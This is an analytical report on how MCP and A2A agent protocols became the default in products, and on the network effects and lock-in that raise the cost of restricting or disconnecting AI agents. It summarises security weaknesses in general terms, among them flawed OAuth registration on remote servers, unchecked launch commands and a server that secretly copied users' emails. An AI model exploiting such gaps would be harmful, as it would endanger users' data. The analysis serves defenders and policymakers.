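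None of these announcements says how many agents use A2A or how many tasks they exchange. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 1,289 contributors from 262 organizations, but that measures work on the protocol's software. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, documentation from a website-analysis software company, lists no verified publisher of an agent card on the open web. This is weak evidence of low use, because companies may run their agents on private networks or share cards only with partners. Xiong and colleagues treat industry sources as evidence of what companies intend, not as independently verified performance, and the support figures for A2A deserve the same caution.

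## How outside access became the default

When MCP came out in November 2024, most AI models couldn't reach their users' files or calendars. Anthropic described even the most sophisticated ones as "trapped behind information silos and legacy systems". Anyone who wanted Claude to read a calendar had to find a suitable server and install it. Two years later, many products include the connection, and some features are useless without it. Restricting access used to mean removing an optional extra, but now it may break a product whose designers took the connection for granted.

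### From add-on to assumption

Model providers first had to train models to use tools. OpenAI trained its first two function-calling models to recognize when a request needed a function and to write the inputs in the right format. MCP has since given researchers more material for such training. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (Tang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes one project, MCP-Flow, that collected 11,536 tools to generate training and test data. A trained model can use a new tool as soon as an application offers it.

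Application makers then built connections into their products. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives Google Calendar as an example. An unofficial calendar server appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on December 5, 2024, ten days after MCP's release. Anthropic added a ready-made calendar tool to Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT that August.

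Programming tools followed a similar path. Microsoft's code editor, VS Code, moved MCP support out of preview in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) support in VS Code is generally available* (2025). GitHub's *Overview of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* lists Visual Studio, Xcode, Eclipse, Cursor, Windsurf and the JetBrains editors among the editors that can now connect to remote servers.

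Meanwhile, software companies published servers for their own products. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) cites an analysis of 116 official servers by Mastouri and colleagues. Of these, 89% relied at least partly on an interface that the company already offered to programmers. The median server gave agents only 19% of the operations available.

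AI applications can't always use a published server. In August 2026 Microsoft released a remote server for Azure DevOps, its service for managing software projects, but Claude, ChatGPT and Cursor couldn't connect to it. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) traces the problem to Microsoft's login system, which didn't support the methods those applications use to register with a server.

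Once enough clients and servers worked together, designers could build features that relied on that compatibility. In January 2026, MCP's maintainers released MCP Apps, an extension that lets a server display a form, dashboard or map inside a chat. According to The Decoder's *MCP Apps, the Model Context Protocol's first official extension*, developers can write one interface for several assistants. This is useful only because those assistants already have MCP clients. GitHub offers an optional agent finder that searches a catalogue for a suitable tool while its coding assistant, Copilot, is working, so nobody has to choose every tool in advance.

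OpenAI lets some ChatGPT users create tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. If the user disconnects Gmail, new Gmail messages can no longer start these tasks.

### What products turn on by default

A product can include an MCP client and still have no outside access. An administrator may have to allow the feature, and the user usually has to sign in to the outside service. OpenAI, for example, calls connections to services such as Google Drive "apps." ChatGPT Business comes with many apps enabled, but it can't read an employee's Drive until somebody authorizes the connection.

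OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, along with documentation from GitHub and Microsoft, gives these starting positions:

| Product | Default | What someone must still do |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Business | Apps on | Authorize access to most services |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | A selected set of apps on in new workspaces; new apps generally off | Enable other apps and authorize access |
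| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | MCP off | An administrator must turn it on |
| GitHub Copilot for individuals | No company policy blocks MCP | Add any outside servers |
| Copilot cloud agent in an enterprise | Agent and third-party servers off | An administrator must enable them |
| Windows 11 preview | Experimental agent features off | The user must turn them on |

OpenAI gives its larger customers more cautious defaults. The actions that let ChatGPT edit Google documents and spreadsheets are on by default in Business but off in Enterprise and Edu. Customers on all three plans can also connect ChatGPT to their own MCP servers, though administrators control who may do so, according to OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*.

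Once someone connects an app, ChatGPT can by default take actions it considers low-risk without asking, unless another setting overrides this. A stricter setting makes ChatGPT ask more often but leaves the app connected, so a user who wants to end the access has to disconnect the app. Administrators can also choose in advance whether to allow all new actions an app gains, only those that read, or none. If they allow all of them, ChatGPT can do more through the app as actions are added, without anyone making another decision.

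The Copilot cloud agent, which works on programming tasks on GitHub's computers, comes with two MCP servers already configured. According to GitHub, one can only read the code project the agent is working on. The other, Playwright, controls a web browser but can open only pages hosted inside the agent's environment, so by default it doesn't provide outside access. An administrator can give the agent more tools, which it then uses without asking for approval.

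An employer can also make access the default for its staff. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connection once for a whole organization. The connection then works the first time employees log in. Claude's directory lists over 950 MCP servers, and millions of people use them every day.

Operating systems have moved more slowly. Microsoft (2025) announced a registry within Windows that agents can use to find MCP servers, and in January 2026 it promoted Windows 11's built-in MCP support to developers, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft is encouraging developers to build next-gen AI agents for Windows 11* (2026). This support includes a File Explorer connector that can read and change a user's files. By default, Windows runs MCP servers in a separate environment with access only to approved resources. According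 to Origin's *ODR* (2026), the support was still in public preview in March 2026 for people who test early versions of Windows, and Microsoft's documentation still labels it a prerelease product. The developer's guide *Getting Started with MCP on Windows* shows that the experimental features are off until the user confirms a warning.

### Stein's count of 177,436 tools

These settings show what products allow, but not which tools people choose. To measure that, Stein searched GitHub for MCP servers with at least one star, which users give to projects they like or want to find again, and added servers from the Smithery registry. Removing duplicates, documentation and unrelated code left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, with 177,436 tools in total.

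Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email. The model also separated servers built for a narrow purpose, such as retrieving data from one service, from general-purpose ones that can browse the web or control a computer. To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from NPM and PyPI, the main public sources of JavaScript and Python packages. The download counts covered only 3,854 of the servers.

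| Measure | Start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | About 4,888 (January 2025) | 177,436 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Share of downloads going to action tools | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| Share of downloads going to general-purpose tools | 41% | 50% |
| Servers that can make payments | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| Share of new servers built with AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

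*How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's own summary of the paper, puts the starting share of action tools at 24%, while the full paper gives 27% throughout. Few people were downloading MCP servers in the protocol's first weeks, so a handful of popular ones could have moved the starting share by several points. With either figure, the share more than doubled. The summary also reports that payment servers grew from 46 to over 1,200 and that 55% of new servers were built with AI help, but those series end in January 2026, a month before the paper's.

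The 65% measures what people gave their agents the ability to do, not how much time agents spend changing things. Stein counted each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a calendar server has one tool for searching and one for adding events, each download counts equally towards perception and action, even if the user only searches. Among servers from registered companies the shift was even larger, from 21% to 71%, so hobby projects don't explain it.

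Most of the shift came from tools that control browsers and computers. General-purpose tools are about 14% of published tools but a much larger share of downloads, and 94% of general-purpose server downloads involved the ability to act. The exact shares are uncertain because human reviewers agreed with the model's general-purpose labels only 72% of the time, compared with 81% for its perception, reasoning and action labels.

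General-purpose tools are also harder to restrict without losing something useful. Stein points out that a tool that transfers cryptocurrency has a clear purpose and a clear risk, whereas a browser can download either a necessary file or malware. A company worried about payments can remove a payment tool and lose only payments, but if the agent pays through a browser, removing the browser also ends its research, form-filling and other browser work.

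The number of servers that can make payments grew about 34-fold, roughly in line with public tools as a whole, which grew about 36-fold over the same period. Stein is more concerned about the type of payment servers than their growth, since many handle cryptocurrency, where transactions can be hard to reverse and regulators have less oversight.

Stein identified AI help from traces that coding agents leave in a project, such as a line crediting Claude Code as a co-author. This method misses projects without such traces, so the true share is probably higher than 62%. When agents can write servers, a shortage of programmers no longer limits the number of tools much. Stein adds that agents may eventually build private tools as they need them, in which case little could be learned from counting public ones.

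In Stein's data, software development and other IT work account for 67% of published tools and 90% of server downloads. The figures are therefore good evidence that programmers have adopted tools that take actions, but much weaker evidence of adoption in offices, hospitals or banks.

### What developers build with MCP

Chidambaram and colleagues looked at a wider range of software, including projects that use MCP as only one component. In June 2026 they searched GitHub and kept 33,319 projects that had at least three stars, three contributors or 50 saved changes. Almost half dated from 2026. New projects peaked at 4,026 in March, the same month research papers on MCP peaked at 136. The later fall in new projects may be partly due to the selection criteria, since recent projects had less time to attract stars and contributors.

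In 93.7% of the projects, developers used MCP to build something else, such as an email assistant or a trading tool. Only 1.4% focused on the security or privacy of MCP itself. Among the 802 research papers, the shares were 57.8% and 12.9%. Most developers treat MCP as a component they can rely on without examining it. But some of the projects may have few users. Just 67 accounts created 1,649 of the projects, and the most prolific account's 295 may have come from a template.

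For *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers. They used a language model to classify the code and checked samples by hand. Of these applications, 81.1% connected through an official software development kit (SDK), a library of ready-made code for building clients and servers. Developers can therefore add an MCP client without learning the details of the protocol.

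In 77.2% of the applications, users could enable or disable particular servers or tools, so switching off a connection is often technically easy. But only 37.2% required a person to approve a call before the tool ran, and 20% had neither control. NextChat, one of the applications, sends the model's request straight to the tool and records it in a log. ChatMCP shows the user a message they must answer before the tool runs. MCP allows either approach. The study covers public code on GitHub, so it can't show how common these controls are in commercial products such as ChatGPT.

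### Downloads, listings and dependence

On the day of the July 2026 release, MCP's maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog that developers were downloading the main SDKs close to half a billion times a month. Anthropic's announcement the same day put the figure at over 400 million, four times as many as at the start of the year. Both figures are far higher than the 14 million server downloads that Stein counted for February. Stein's count is for an earlier month and covers finished servers, not the SDKs that programmers use to build clients and servers.

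Neither figure measures the number of users. A company that tests its software on a fresh machine 50 times a day may download the same package 50 times without adding a user, and a million people could use a remote server without downloading anything. Stein's data also leaves out ready-made connections such as those in Claude's directory, and Stein warns that the data may mostly reflect tools that developers are trying out.

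Download counts also don't measure how often agents call tools. Stein cites an analysis of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, in which tool calling accounted for about 15% of all text processed by late 2025. That figure is closer to a measure of actual use, but it covers only one service.

Marketplace listings show how many servers people have published and advertised, but not how many people use them. Tang and colleagues found 368,754 valid listings across 17 marketplaces, which led to only 124,267 different projects, or about three listings per project. From those projects they extracted 1.33 million tools, over seven times as many as Stein found. Tang's team read the source code and included projects without any stars, whereas Stein relied on developers' descriptions.

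Measuring dependence requires knowing what stops working when access ends. Reading an MCP application's code rarely reveals this, because the model decides which outside functions to call during each conversation, whereas ordinary software specifies them in its code. Majeed and colleagues also found that 85.2% of applications list their servers in a file, but developers haven't agreed on a name for it. The most common name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of the applications with such a file, so an automated search for connected servers can miss many of them.

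A business may also depend on a service without depending on any particular server. Tang and colleagues found 18 tools from different servers that send email through Gmail. If one disappears, the business can switch to another, but all 18 stop working if Google blocks access to Gmail. They estimate that 98.5% of tools have at least one alternative, although nearly a quarter of the distinct capabilities they identified come from only one tool.

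Some access doesn't go through MCP. Mayank Parmar, the developer who edits Windows Latest, regularly uses the coding agent Claude Code and finds the ordinary Windows command line sufficient for it. Counting MCP use would leave this out, and turning off MCP wouldn't necessarily end it.

Companies sometimes publish figures that come closer to measuring dependence. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, reported on the Model Context Protocol blog that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' monthly interactive queries. If the agents lost access, engineers might type the queries themselves, or they might no longer have the time or the people to do it.

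## Network effects, switching costs and the cost of disconnecting

Since the 1980s, economists have studied why people keep using a standard they wouldn't choose if they were starting again. Their work helps explain why a business might struggle to leave MCP or A2A. It is much less useful for understanding a business that wants to disconnect its AI system altogether, because most of it concerns typewriters, railways and video recorders, which people kept using whichever standard prevailed.

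### How a standard gains value from its users

In *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, Katz and Shapiro (1985) distinguished direct network effects from indirect ones. The effect is direct for telephones, which become more useful as more households get one because there are more people to call. It is indirect for personal computers, which become more useful as more people buy the same kind because software companies then write more programs for them.

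A2A mostly has direct network effects, since an agent can use it to hand tasks only to other agents that support it. MCP's network effects are mostly indirect. A Claude user gains nothing directly when a neighbour starts using ChatGPT, but software companies have more reason to publish MCP servers as more people use applications with MCP clients.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to r + v(y) for a product, where r is what the product alone is worth to the buyer, y is the number of people the buyer expects to join the product's network, and v(y) is the value of a network that size. As y grows, v(y) rises, but each new member adds less than the one before.

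Buyers have to decide before they know how large the network will be, so their expectations can be self-fulfilling. If they expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and that seller does dominate. This is one reason to announce a long list of partners, as Google did when it launched A2A with more than 50. The list gave developers grounds to expect a large network before anyone had built much of it.

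The size of the network also depends on whether different companies' products work together. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when compatibility would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Anthropic had little to lose by opening MCP, because the protocol was new and had no large network. When OpenAI adopted it four months later, the two companies' users and tools became part of one network.

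That made it easier to leave either company, because a business can keep its MCP servers when it switches between Claude and ChatGPT. But a rival protocol now has to compete with the combined network, which makes MCP itself harder to leave.

### How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models two technologies that both improve as more people adopt them. Half the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. They arrive in random order, and each chooses whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it.

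The economic historian Puffert gives a numerical version in *Path Dependence*. Someone who prefers technology A initially gets a payoff of 10 from A and 8 from B, and someone who prefers B gets the reverse. Each technology's payoff rises by 1 for every 10 people who have adopted it. Once A leads by more than 20 adopters, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone who arrives after that chooses A and its lead keeps growing.

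Under these assumptions, one technology eventually takes the whole market, but nobody can predict which one from people's preferences alone. A small subsidy might decide the outcome early on but can't reverse it after lock-in. Arthur's result depends on the payoffs continuing to rise. If they level off, the two technologies can share the market. That could happen with agent protocols, because an assistant that already connects to every service its user needs gains little from another thousand servers.

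The winner can also be the worse technology. In another of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and 19 to someone who adopts it after 90 others. For B, the figures are 4 and 31. Each new adopter chooses A because it is worth more at the time, although B would have been worth more than A after 30 adoptions.

*Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) examines how a standard's existing users, its installed base, affect the move to a new standard. If these users can only switch gradually, the first to switch bear most of the temporary burden of incompatibility. This can keep everyone on the old standard, which Farrell and Saloner call excess inertia. The opposite problem, excess momentum, is that a market can switch too readily, because newcomers who choose the new standard don't bear the harm to users who stay on the old one.

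Railways show how a standard can outlast all the equipment built for it. Puffert traces the most common track gauge, 4 feet 8½ inches, to horse-drawn coal carts near Newcastle in England. Engineers have usually favoured a wider gauge, but track and wheels wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit the parts that remain. A railway that changed gauge on its own would also have lost its through traffic with neighbouring lines. MCP clients and servers also have to match, although software can support two protocols at once far more easily than a train can run on two gauges.

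### The case that harmful lock-in is rare

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that early choices constrain later ones, but deny that this usually means the early choice was a mistake. A choice can be costly to reverse and still be as good as any alternative. A better alternative may also become apparent only later, in which case people chose sensibly given what they knew. In their view, the market has failed only if people knew of a better option they could feasibly have reached and didn't take it. If arranging a switch would cost more than it would gain, staying with the existing choice is efficient.

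Liebowitz and Margolis also expect somebody to profit from preventing an avoidable loss. In the example where B is eventually worth more, B's owner could sell it below cost to the first adopters and raise the price later. In a separate paper on network externalities, they argue that ownership and contracts can deal with many network effects. For instance, a company that owns a whole network has a reason to consider what each new member is worth to the others.

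The best-known dispute is over the QWERTY keyboard. The economist Paul David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools happened to teach it first, and that this later kept out the superior Dvorak keyboard. Puffert writes that Liebowitz and Margolis showed the claims of a dramatic advantage for Dvorak came from dubious experiments, and cited studies that put the advantage at 2% to 6% at most. But they didn't address David's point about typing schools. QWERTY may therefore have become the standard by chance without doing much harm.

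Forecasts of lock-in can also be wrong. Spulber (2008), another critic, points out that the European Commission wrongly predicted that Microsoft's Media Player would dominate its rivals. Puffert's main reply to the critics is that people often can't foresee which technology will turn out better, so nobody knows which one to subsidize.

Part of the critics' argument applies to MCP. The large AI companies already work together in the AAIF, where they could agree on a joint change that would benefit them all. But no company owns the protocol, and a company that paid businesses to move to a safer open standard would have trouble recovering the money.

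A safer standard would also benefit people outside any such agreement. If a company's assistant leaks a customer's medical records, the customer bears much of the harm but has no say in which protocol the company uses. Switching could therefore be worthwhile for society even if it isn't for the businesses that would pay for it.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described how people can change a technology cheaply while it is new but don't yet know what effects it will have. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

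The dilemma can arise without network effects or a rival standard. A shop that lays off its refund staff becomes more dependent on its AI assistant even if no other shop has one.

Anyone writing rules for MCP in its first weeks could have failed to foresee how its use would change. At that time people mostly downloaded tools for reading and analysing data, but by February 2026 tools that take actions made up most of the downloads Stein counted.

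*The Internet of Physical AI Agents* (Morabito and Tatipamula, 2026) applies a similar concern to robots, vehicles and medical devices. It warns of "agentic ossification", in which companies lock in how agents identify themselves, communicate and stay safe before anyone fully understands the long-term consequences. Developers change models and tool interfaces within days or weeks, but a hospital may use a machine for decades, and updating it may require a new safety certification.

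Morabito and Tatipamula argue from the history of the internet and connected devices but don't measure how hard agent protocols are to change. MCP hasn't become rigid yet. Its maintainers removed the session from the protocol in July 2026, 20 months after its release, even though this broke compatibility.

Collingridge recommended favouring technologies that people can still correct after widespread adoption. For the shop, this might mean keeping a few employees who can issue refunds by hand. The shop would have to pay them even in years when the assistant works perfectly.

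### Switching and disconnecting in numbers

An invented example puts numbers on the difference between leaving a standard and losing access. As in Katz and Shapiro's model, the value of a standard to each business has a stand-alone part and a network part:

- The old standard is worth 10 + 20s, where s is the share of other businesses that use it.
- A safer standard is worth 14 + 20s, where s is the share of other businesses that use the safer standard.
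- Switching costs each business 3.
- A business with no outside access gets 0.

If everyone uses the old standard, each business gets 10 + 20 = 30. A business that switches alone gets 14 + 0 − 3 = 11, because nobody else uses the new standard. If everyone switches, each gets 14 + 20 − 3 = 31.

| Choice | If one business does it alone | If every business does it |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the safer standard | 11 | 31 |
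| Disconnect | 0 | 0 |

Everyone would gain 1 from a joint switch, but whoever goes first loses 19 until others follow. If a share m of the other businesses has already switched, the next one does better by switching when

14 + 20m − 3 > 10 + 20(1 − m),

which means m has to exceed 0.475. Somebody therefore has to persuade or require just under half of the businesses to move, and the rest will then follow in their own interest. A government can do this. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, gives the example of Britain's Gauge Act of 1846, which settled a costly dispute over the width of railway track.

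Software that works with both standards could also solve the problem. A business that used it could switch alone and keep the 20 it gets from the network, so it would gain from switching if the software cost less than 1.

Liebowitz and Margolis's objection applies here too. If switching cost 5 instead of 3, a joint switch would leave each business with 29. The businesses would then be right to keep their current standard, unless the safer one also protected other people.

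A business that disconnects gets 0 whether or not others do the same. It loses 30 because the AI system no longer does the work that depended on access, and an agreement among businesses wouldn't replace that work.

An agreement to disconnect together can still prevent losses to competitors. Suppose a business that disconnects alone also loses customers worth 8 to connected rivals, which leaves it with −8. If every business disconnects, none has a connected rival and each gets 0. The agreement saves each business 8, but each is still 30 worse off than when it was connected.

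The figure of 0 applies only if nothing replaces the access. If employees could take over some of the work and produce a net value of 12, disconnecting would cost 18 instead of 30. The example also leaves out any harm the AI system might do while connected. A business that expected a compromised tool to cause losses of 50 would be better off disconnecting.

### What a restriction costs

The total cost of a restriction has four parts:

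cost of restriction = lost work + replacement + coordination + customers lost to rivals.

If a shop takes away its assistant's ability to issue refunds, the costs might look like this:

| Cost | For the shop | If rival shops face the same restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Lost work | Refunds that go out late or not at all | Stays the same |
| Replacement | Wages for refund staff, or the price of a safer connection | May fall if shops share a new system, or rise if they compete for staff |
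| Coordination | Agreeing on a date and a new process with suppliers | Usually rises, because more companies have to agree |
| Customers lost to rivals | Shoppers who leave for a store with instant refunds | Mostly disappears |

The cost of disconnecting shifts over time from lost work to replacement. On the first day, the shop may have nobody to issue refunds, so most of the cost is lost work. As it hires people, the backlog shrinks and the wage bill grows. A restriction announced three months ahead therefore costs less than a sudden one, although a shop that has just discovered a compromised tool can't wait three months.

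If the restriction covers only one server, the shop can often switch to another server easily, but switching doesn't help if the restriction covers the service behind the servers, such as Gmail.

When a shop loses customers, other shops gain most of the sales, so the economy loses much less than the shop does. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly distinguish transfers of money from real losses. A regulator who added up every shop's lost customers would therefore overstate the cost of a restriction.

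A law that covers every shop in a country protects each shop from domestic competitors, but not from foreign ones that can keep their assistants connected. Jedlička expects AI rules in the United States, the European Union and China to remain different, so this problem is likely to persist.

Jedlička also suggests that people whose jobs depend on AI could join AI companies in defending it, while workers displaced by AI organize against it. Either group could change how politically difficult it is to restrict AI. Jedlička presents this as one plausible future and supports it with historical parallels, including the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812.

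These costs are hard to estimate for AI agents. Even a measure of the work agents do, such as Honeycomb's count of queries, doesn't show how much of that work people would take over if the agents were disconnected.

### How a standard can raise or lower the cost

A shared standard can make more work depend on access while also making each connection easier to control. Another invented example compares the two effects.

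Suppose one company writes custom code for each of its 50 connections, while a similar company has 200 because it uses MCP, which makes them easier to build. Each connection saves employees two hours of work a week. An engineer needs four hours to restrict a custom connection, or 200 hours for all 50. The company that uses MCP sends all its calls through a gateway, so it can cover every connection with one policy that takes 60 hours to write and test.

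If both companies cut every connection, the company with custom code spends 200 hours on engineering and loses 100 hours of work a week. The MCP company spends 60 hours on engineering but loses 400 hours of work a week. After one week the totals are 300 and 460 hours, and the gap grows by 300 hours each week after that.

Suppose the companies want to block only payments, which the first company can make through one custom connection and the MCP company through four MCP connections. The first company still has to check all 50 connections to find the right one. If both companies move their payments to an approved tool within a week, the totals are 200 + 2 = 202 hours for the first company and 60 + 8 = 68 hours for the MCP company. If neither can find a replacement, the MCP company's advantage shrinks by six hours a week and disappears after about 23 weeks.

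A standard is therefore most likely to raise the cost when a restriction is broad and lasting and the AI system's work has no good substitute. It is most likely to lower the cost when people want to block a few kinds of action and can do the affected work another way.

The result also depends on whether the standard caused the 150 extra connections. If the first company would have built 200 custom connections anyway, restricting them would take 800 hours instead of 60, and both companies would lose the same amount of work. The standard would then reduce the hours needed for every restriction in the example.

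The single policy works only if calls pass through the gateway in a form the gateway can interpret, and A2A's plain-language requests may not.

### Chan and colleagues' lock-in argument

Chan and colleagues warn that if many organizations adopt insecure or otherwise harmful infrastructure for AI agents, they could find it hard to reverse that choice. An organization that leaves a common protocol may lose important traffic, and it may see the benefits of leaving only after enough others have left. A small developer with a better protocol might still fail to attract users, because a large company can build on its existing network of partners.

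Chan and colleagues give the example of the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which internet networks use to announce which addresses they can reach. BGP doesn't verify these announcements. In 2008 a Pakistani internet provider tried to block YouTube within the country and accidentally sent out routing information that brought the site down worldwide. Even so, networks have been slow to adopt a version of BGP that can verify routes. Chan and colleagues conclude that agent infrastructure needs effective procedures for updates.

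This is a strong argument about switching. It explains why a business that moves alone falls from 30 to 11 in the first invented example, and it covers coordination and some of the customers lost to rivals in the breakdown of costs. But it doesn't apply to most of the cost of disconnecting, which is the work that goes undone when an AI system loses access. A company can disconnect an AI system without waiting for others to change standards, just as it can take its own TCP/IP network offline without waiting for everyone else to replace BGP.

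Liebowitz and Margolis would also ask whether verified routes are worth the cost of adopting them. Slow adoption alone doesn't prove that the networks are making a mistake. But an operator that leaves its routes unverified can cause failures for people who aren't its customers, so the answer depends on more than the operator's own costs and benefits.

Lock-in doesn't raise the cost of disconnecting, but it can still affect the decision by removing a cheaper alternative. Suppose a safer protocol let the shop forbid its support agent from passing refund requests to other companies' agents, which A2A has no standard way to do. If businesses can't coordinate a move to that protocol, the shop may have to choose between accepting the risk and cutting the connection. In the invented example, a joint switch costs each business 3, while disconnecting costs it 30.

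## Adding restrictions to a protocol already in use

The shop could keep its connection and reduce the risk if A2A's maintainers added the missing restriction to the protocol. Bucknall and colleagues argue from the history of the internet that such additions take more work as more software relies on a protocol. They call the shortfall that builds up when developers put off security a "security deficit", which somebody has to fix later.

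### How slowly the internet became safer

Most early internet users were academics who trusted one another, so the designers of its protocols gave security little priority. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and disabled over 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of those online. Around the same time, Steve Bellovin pointed out in a paper that TCP/IP had no way to verify a message's source address, so an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer.

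The web also started without encryption, so anyone between a reader and a website could read or alter what passed between them. Engineers had standardized a remedy, HTTPS, by 2000, but for years it was mostly sites handling payments that used it, because the card industry required it. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default, and most smaller sites didn't support HTTPS at all. Bucknall and colleagues describe similar delays with three other standards:

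| Standard | What it adds | Published | How far it has spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encryption for web pages | 2000 | Still not the default on half of the most popular sites in 2017 |
| IPv6 | A successor to the internet's addressing system | 1998 | About 50% of internet users |
| DNSSEC | Signatures for the directory that turns website names into numeric addresses | 2005 | Under 10% |
| RPKI | Checks on the routes that networks announce through BGP | 2012 | About 50%, reached only recently |

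Cost was the main obstacle to HTTPS. Website owners had to buy a certificate, which browsers use to confirm that they have reached the real site. Even experts found the setup too complex. Owners who didn't adopt HTTPS lost little, since most of the risk fell on visitors.

A computer that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only the older IPv4, so early adopters of IPv6 had to pay to run both. IPv6 is the weakest of the four examples, though, because its main purpose is to provide more addresses, not to stop attacks.

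DNSSEC offers little benefit to early adopters, because signing a website's directory entry protects visitors only if their software checks signatures, and checking achieves little while few sites sign. RPKI has a similar problem, which helps explain why networks took so long to guard against mistakes like the one that took YouTube offline in 2008.

HTTPS became common only after other organizations changed the incentives for website owners. Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates and automated much of the setup. Browser makers started warning visitors about unencrypted sites, so owners who did not switch risked losing visitors. The US government ordered all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

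Bucknall and colleagues suggest equivalents for MCP: free tools that scan and certify servers, SDKs that warn users when an agent connects to an uncertified server, and large companies or government agencies that require certification. But they add that these measures can only spread protections that the specification already defines, and it doesn't yet define many of the important ones.

All four standards spread slowly, so they show how a delay can happen but not how often protocols avoid one. MCP may also have less time to add restrictions than the internet did. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP had over 70,000 potential servers after 15 months, while the internet took about two decades to reach that many hosts. Even Stein's lower final count of 19,388 means that MCP grew very fast.

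### MCP's authorization rules

MCP's first version had no authorization rules for remote servers. When the maintainers added some, they based them on OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. They have since revised the rules in every version, as Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, sets out:

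| Version | Change to authorization |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | None defined |
| March 2025 | An optional framework based on OAuth |
| June 2025 | New protections against a malicious server obtaining credentials meant for another service |
| November 2025 | A new way for applications to register, recommended over the existing one |
| July 2026 | The older registration method deprecated; clients must check which login service sent a response |

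The older method is Dynamic Client Registration (DCR). Login services usually require a developer to register an application in advance, but an MCP server may receive requests from many applications that its operator doesn't know. DCR lets an application register itself when it connects. According to Bucknall and colleagues, server developers often lacked the expertise to implement DCR correctly. Under the replacement, Client ID Metadata Documents, an application publishes a description of itself at a web address, and the login service reads it there.

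Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) remained as a fallback so that older software would keep working. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, tested how well servers had implemented DCR. They found 7,973 live remote servers, of which 2,428 used OAuth and 1,118 advertised DCR. After removing duplicates and servers they couldn't test, they had 119 left. All 119 had at least one security flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in DCR.

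The 96.6% doesn't apply to MCP servers in general. Zhou's team chose servers that supported DCR because they couldn't automate tests of the others. They also had to leave out 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may have been better protected. Still, almost every server they could test had implemented DCR unsafely.

MCP's maintainers took only eight months to recommend something better than DCR. But the internet's long delays mostly came after engineers had agreed on a remedy, so quick changes to the specification don't refute Bucknall and colleagues. Refuting them would require evidence that the people who run servers and applications also update them quickly.

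### The dispute over verified manifests

In April 2026, the company OX Security objected to how MCP's official SDKs start local servers. An application's settings include the command that starts each server, and the SDK passes that command to the operating system without checking it. OX proposed that clients start only servers with a verified manifest, a file in which the publisher describes the server.

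Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined, and Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reports that the company called the behaviour "expected". Its reason was that MCP assumes a client's settings are trustworthy, so each application's developer has to control who can change them. The maintainers later clarified this position in the Model Context Protocol security policy, which also lists behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities.

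Anthropic's position makes sense for a programmer who chooses which programs to run on a personal computer, but it is less convincing for a commercial product that lets customers or outside content influence the settings. OX confirmed the problem on six live platforms with paying customers, so some developers hadn't added the safeguards Anthropic expected. A change to the SDKs could have protected many applications at once, much as browser makers changed the web without persuading each website owner.

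Bucknall and colleagues point out that the manifest rule would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Publishers would have had to write manifests, and client developers to enforce them. But this disruption doesn't fully explain Anthropic's decision. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post, says Anthropic also rejected three other proposals: a list of permitted commands, a setting developers would have to turn on for riskier launches, and verification standards for marketplaces. The setting, at least, would probably have been much less disruptive.

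Anthropic's stated reason would also have applied on the day it released MCP, when there were no servers to break. The dispute is therefore better evidence of disagreement over who is responsible for security than of lock-in. Lock-in would matter more if the maintainers changed their minds, because the number of servers that would need manifests keeps growing.

Manifests would also need information that nobody collects in one place. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) examined all 21,643 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026. None of the 72,606 version records listed a server's tools, because the registry's format has no field for them, so a client can't use those records to check whether a server still offers the tools that somebody approved.

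Even a verified publisher can turn dishonest. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial server for the email service Postmark that built trust over 15 versions, then secretly began copying users' emails to an outside server. A manifest could help a client identify the publisher and refuse later versions, but only after somebody noticed the copying.

### How quickly software moved to the July 2026 release

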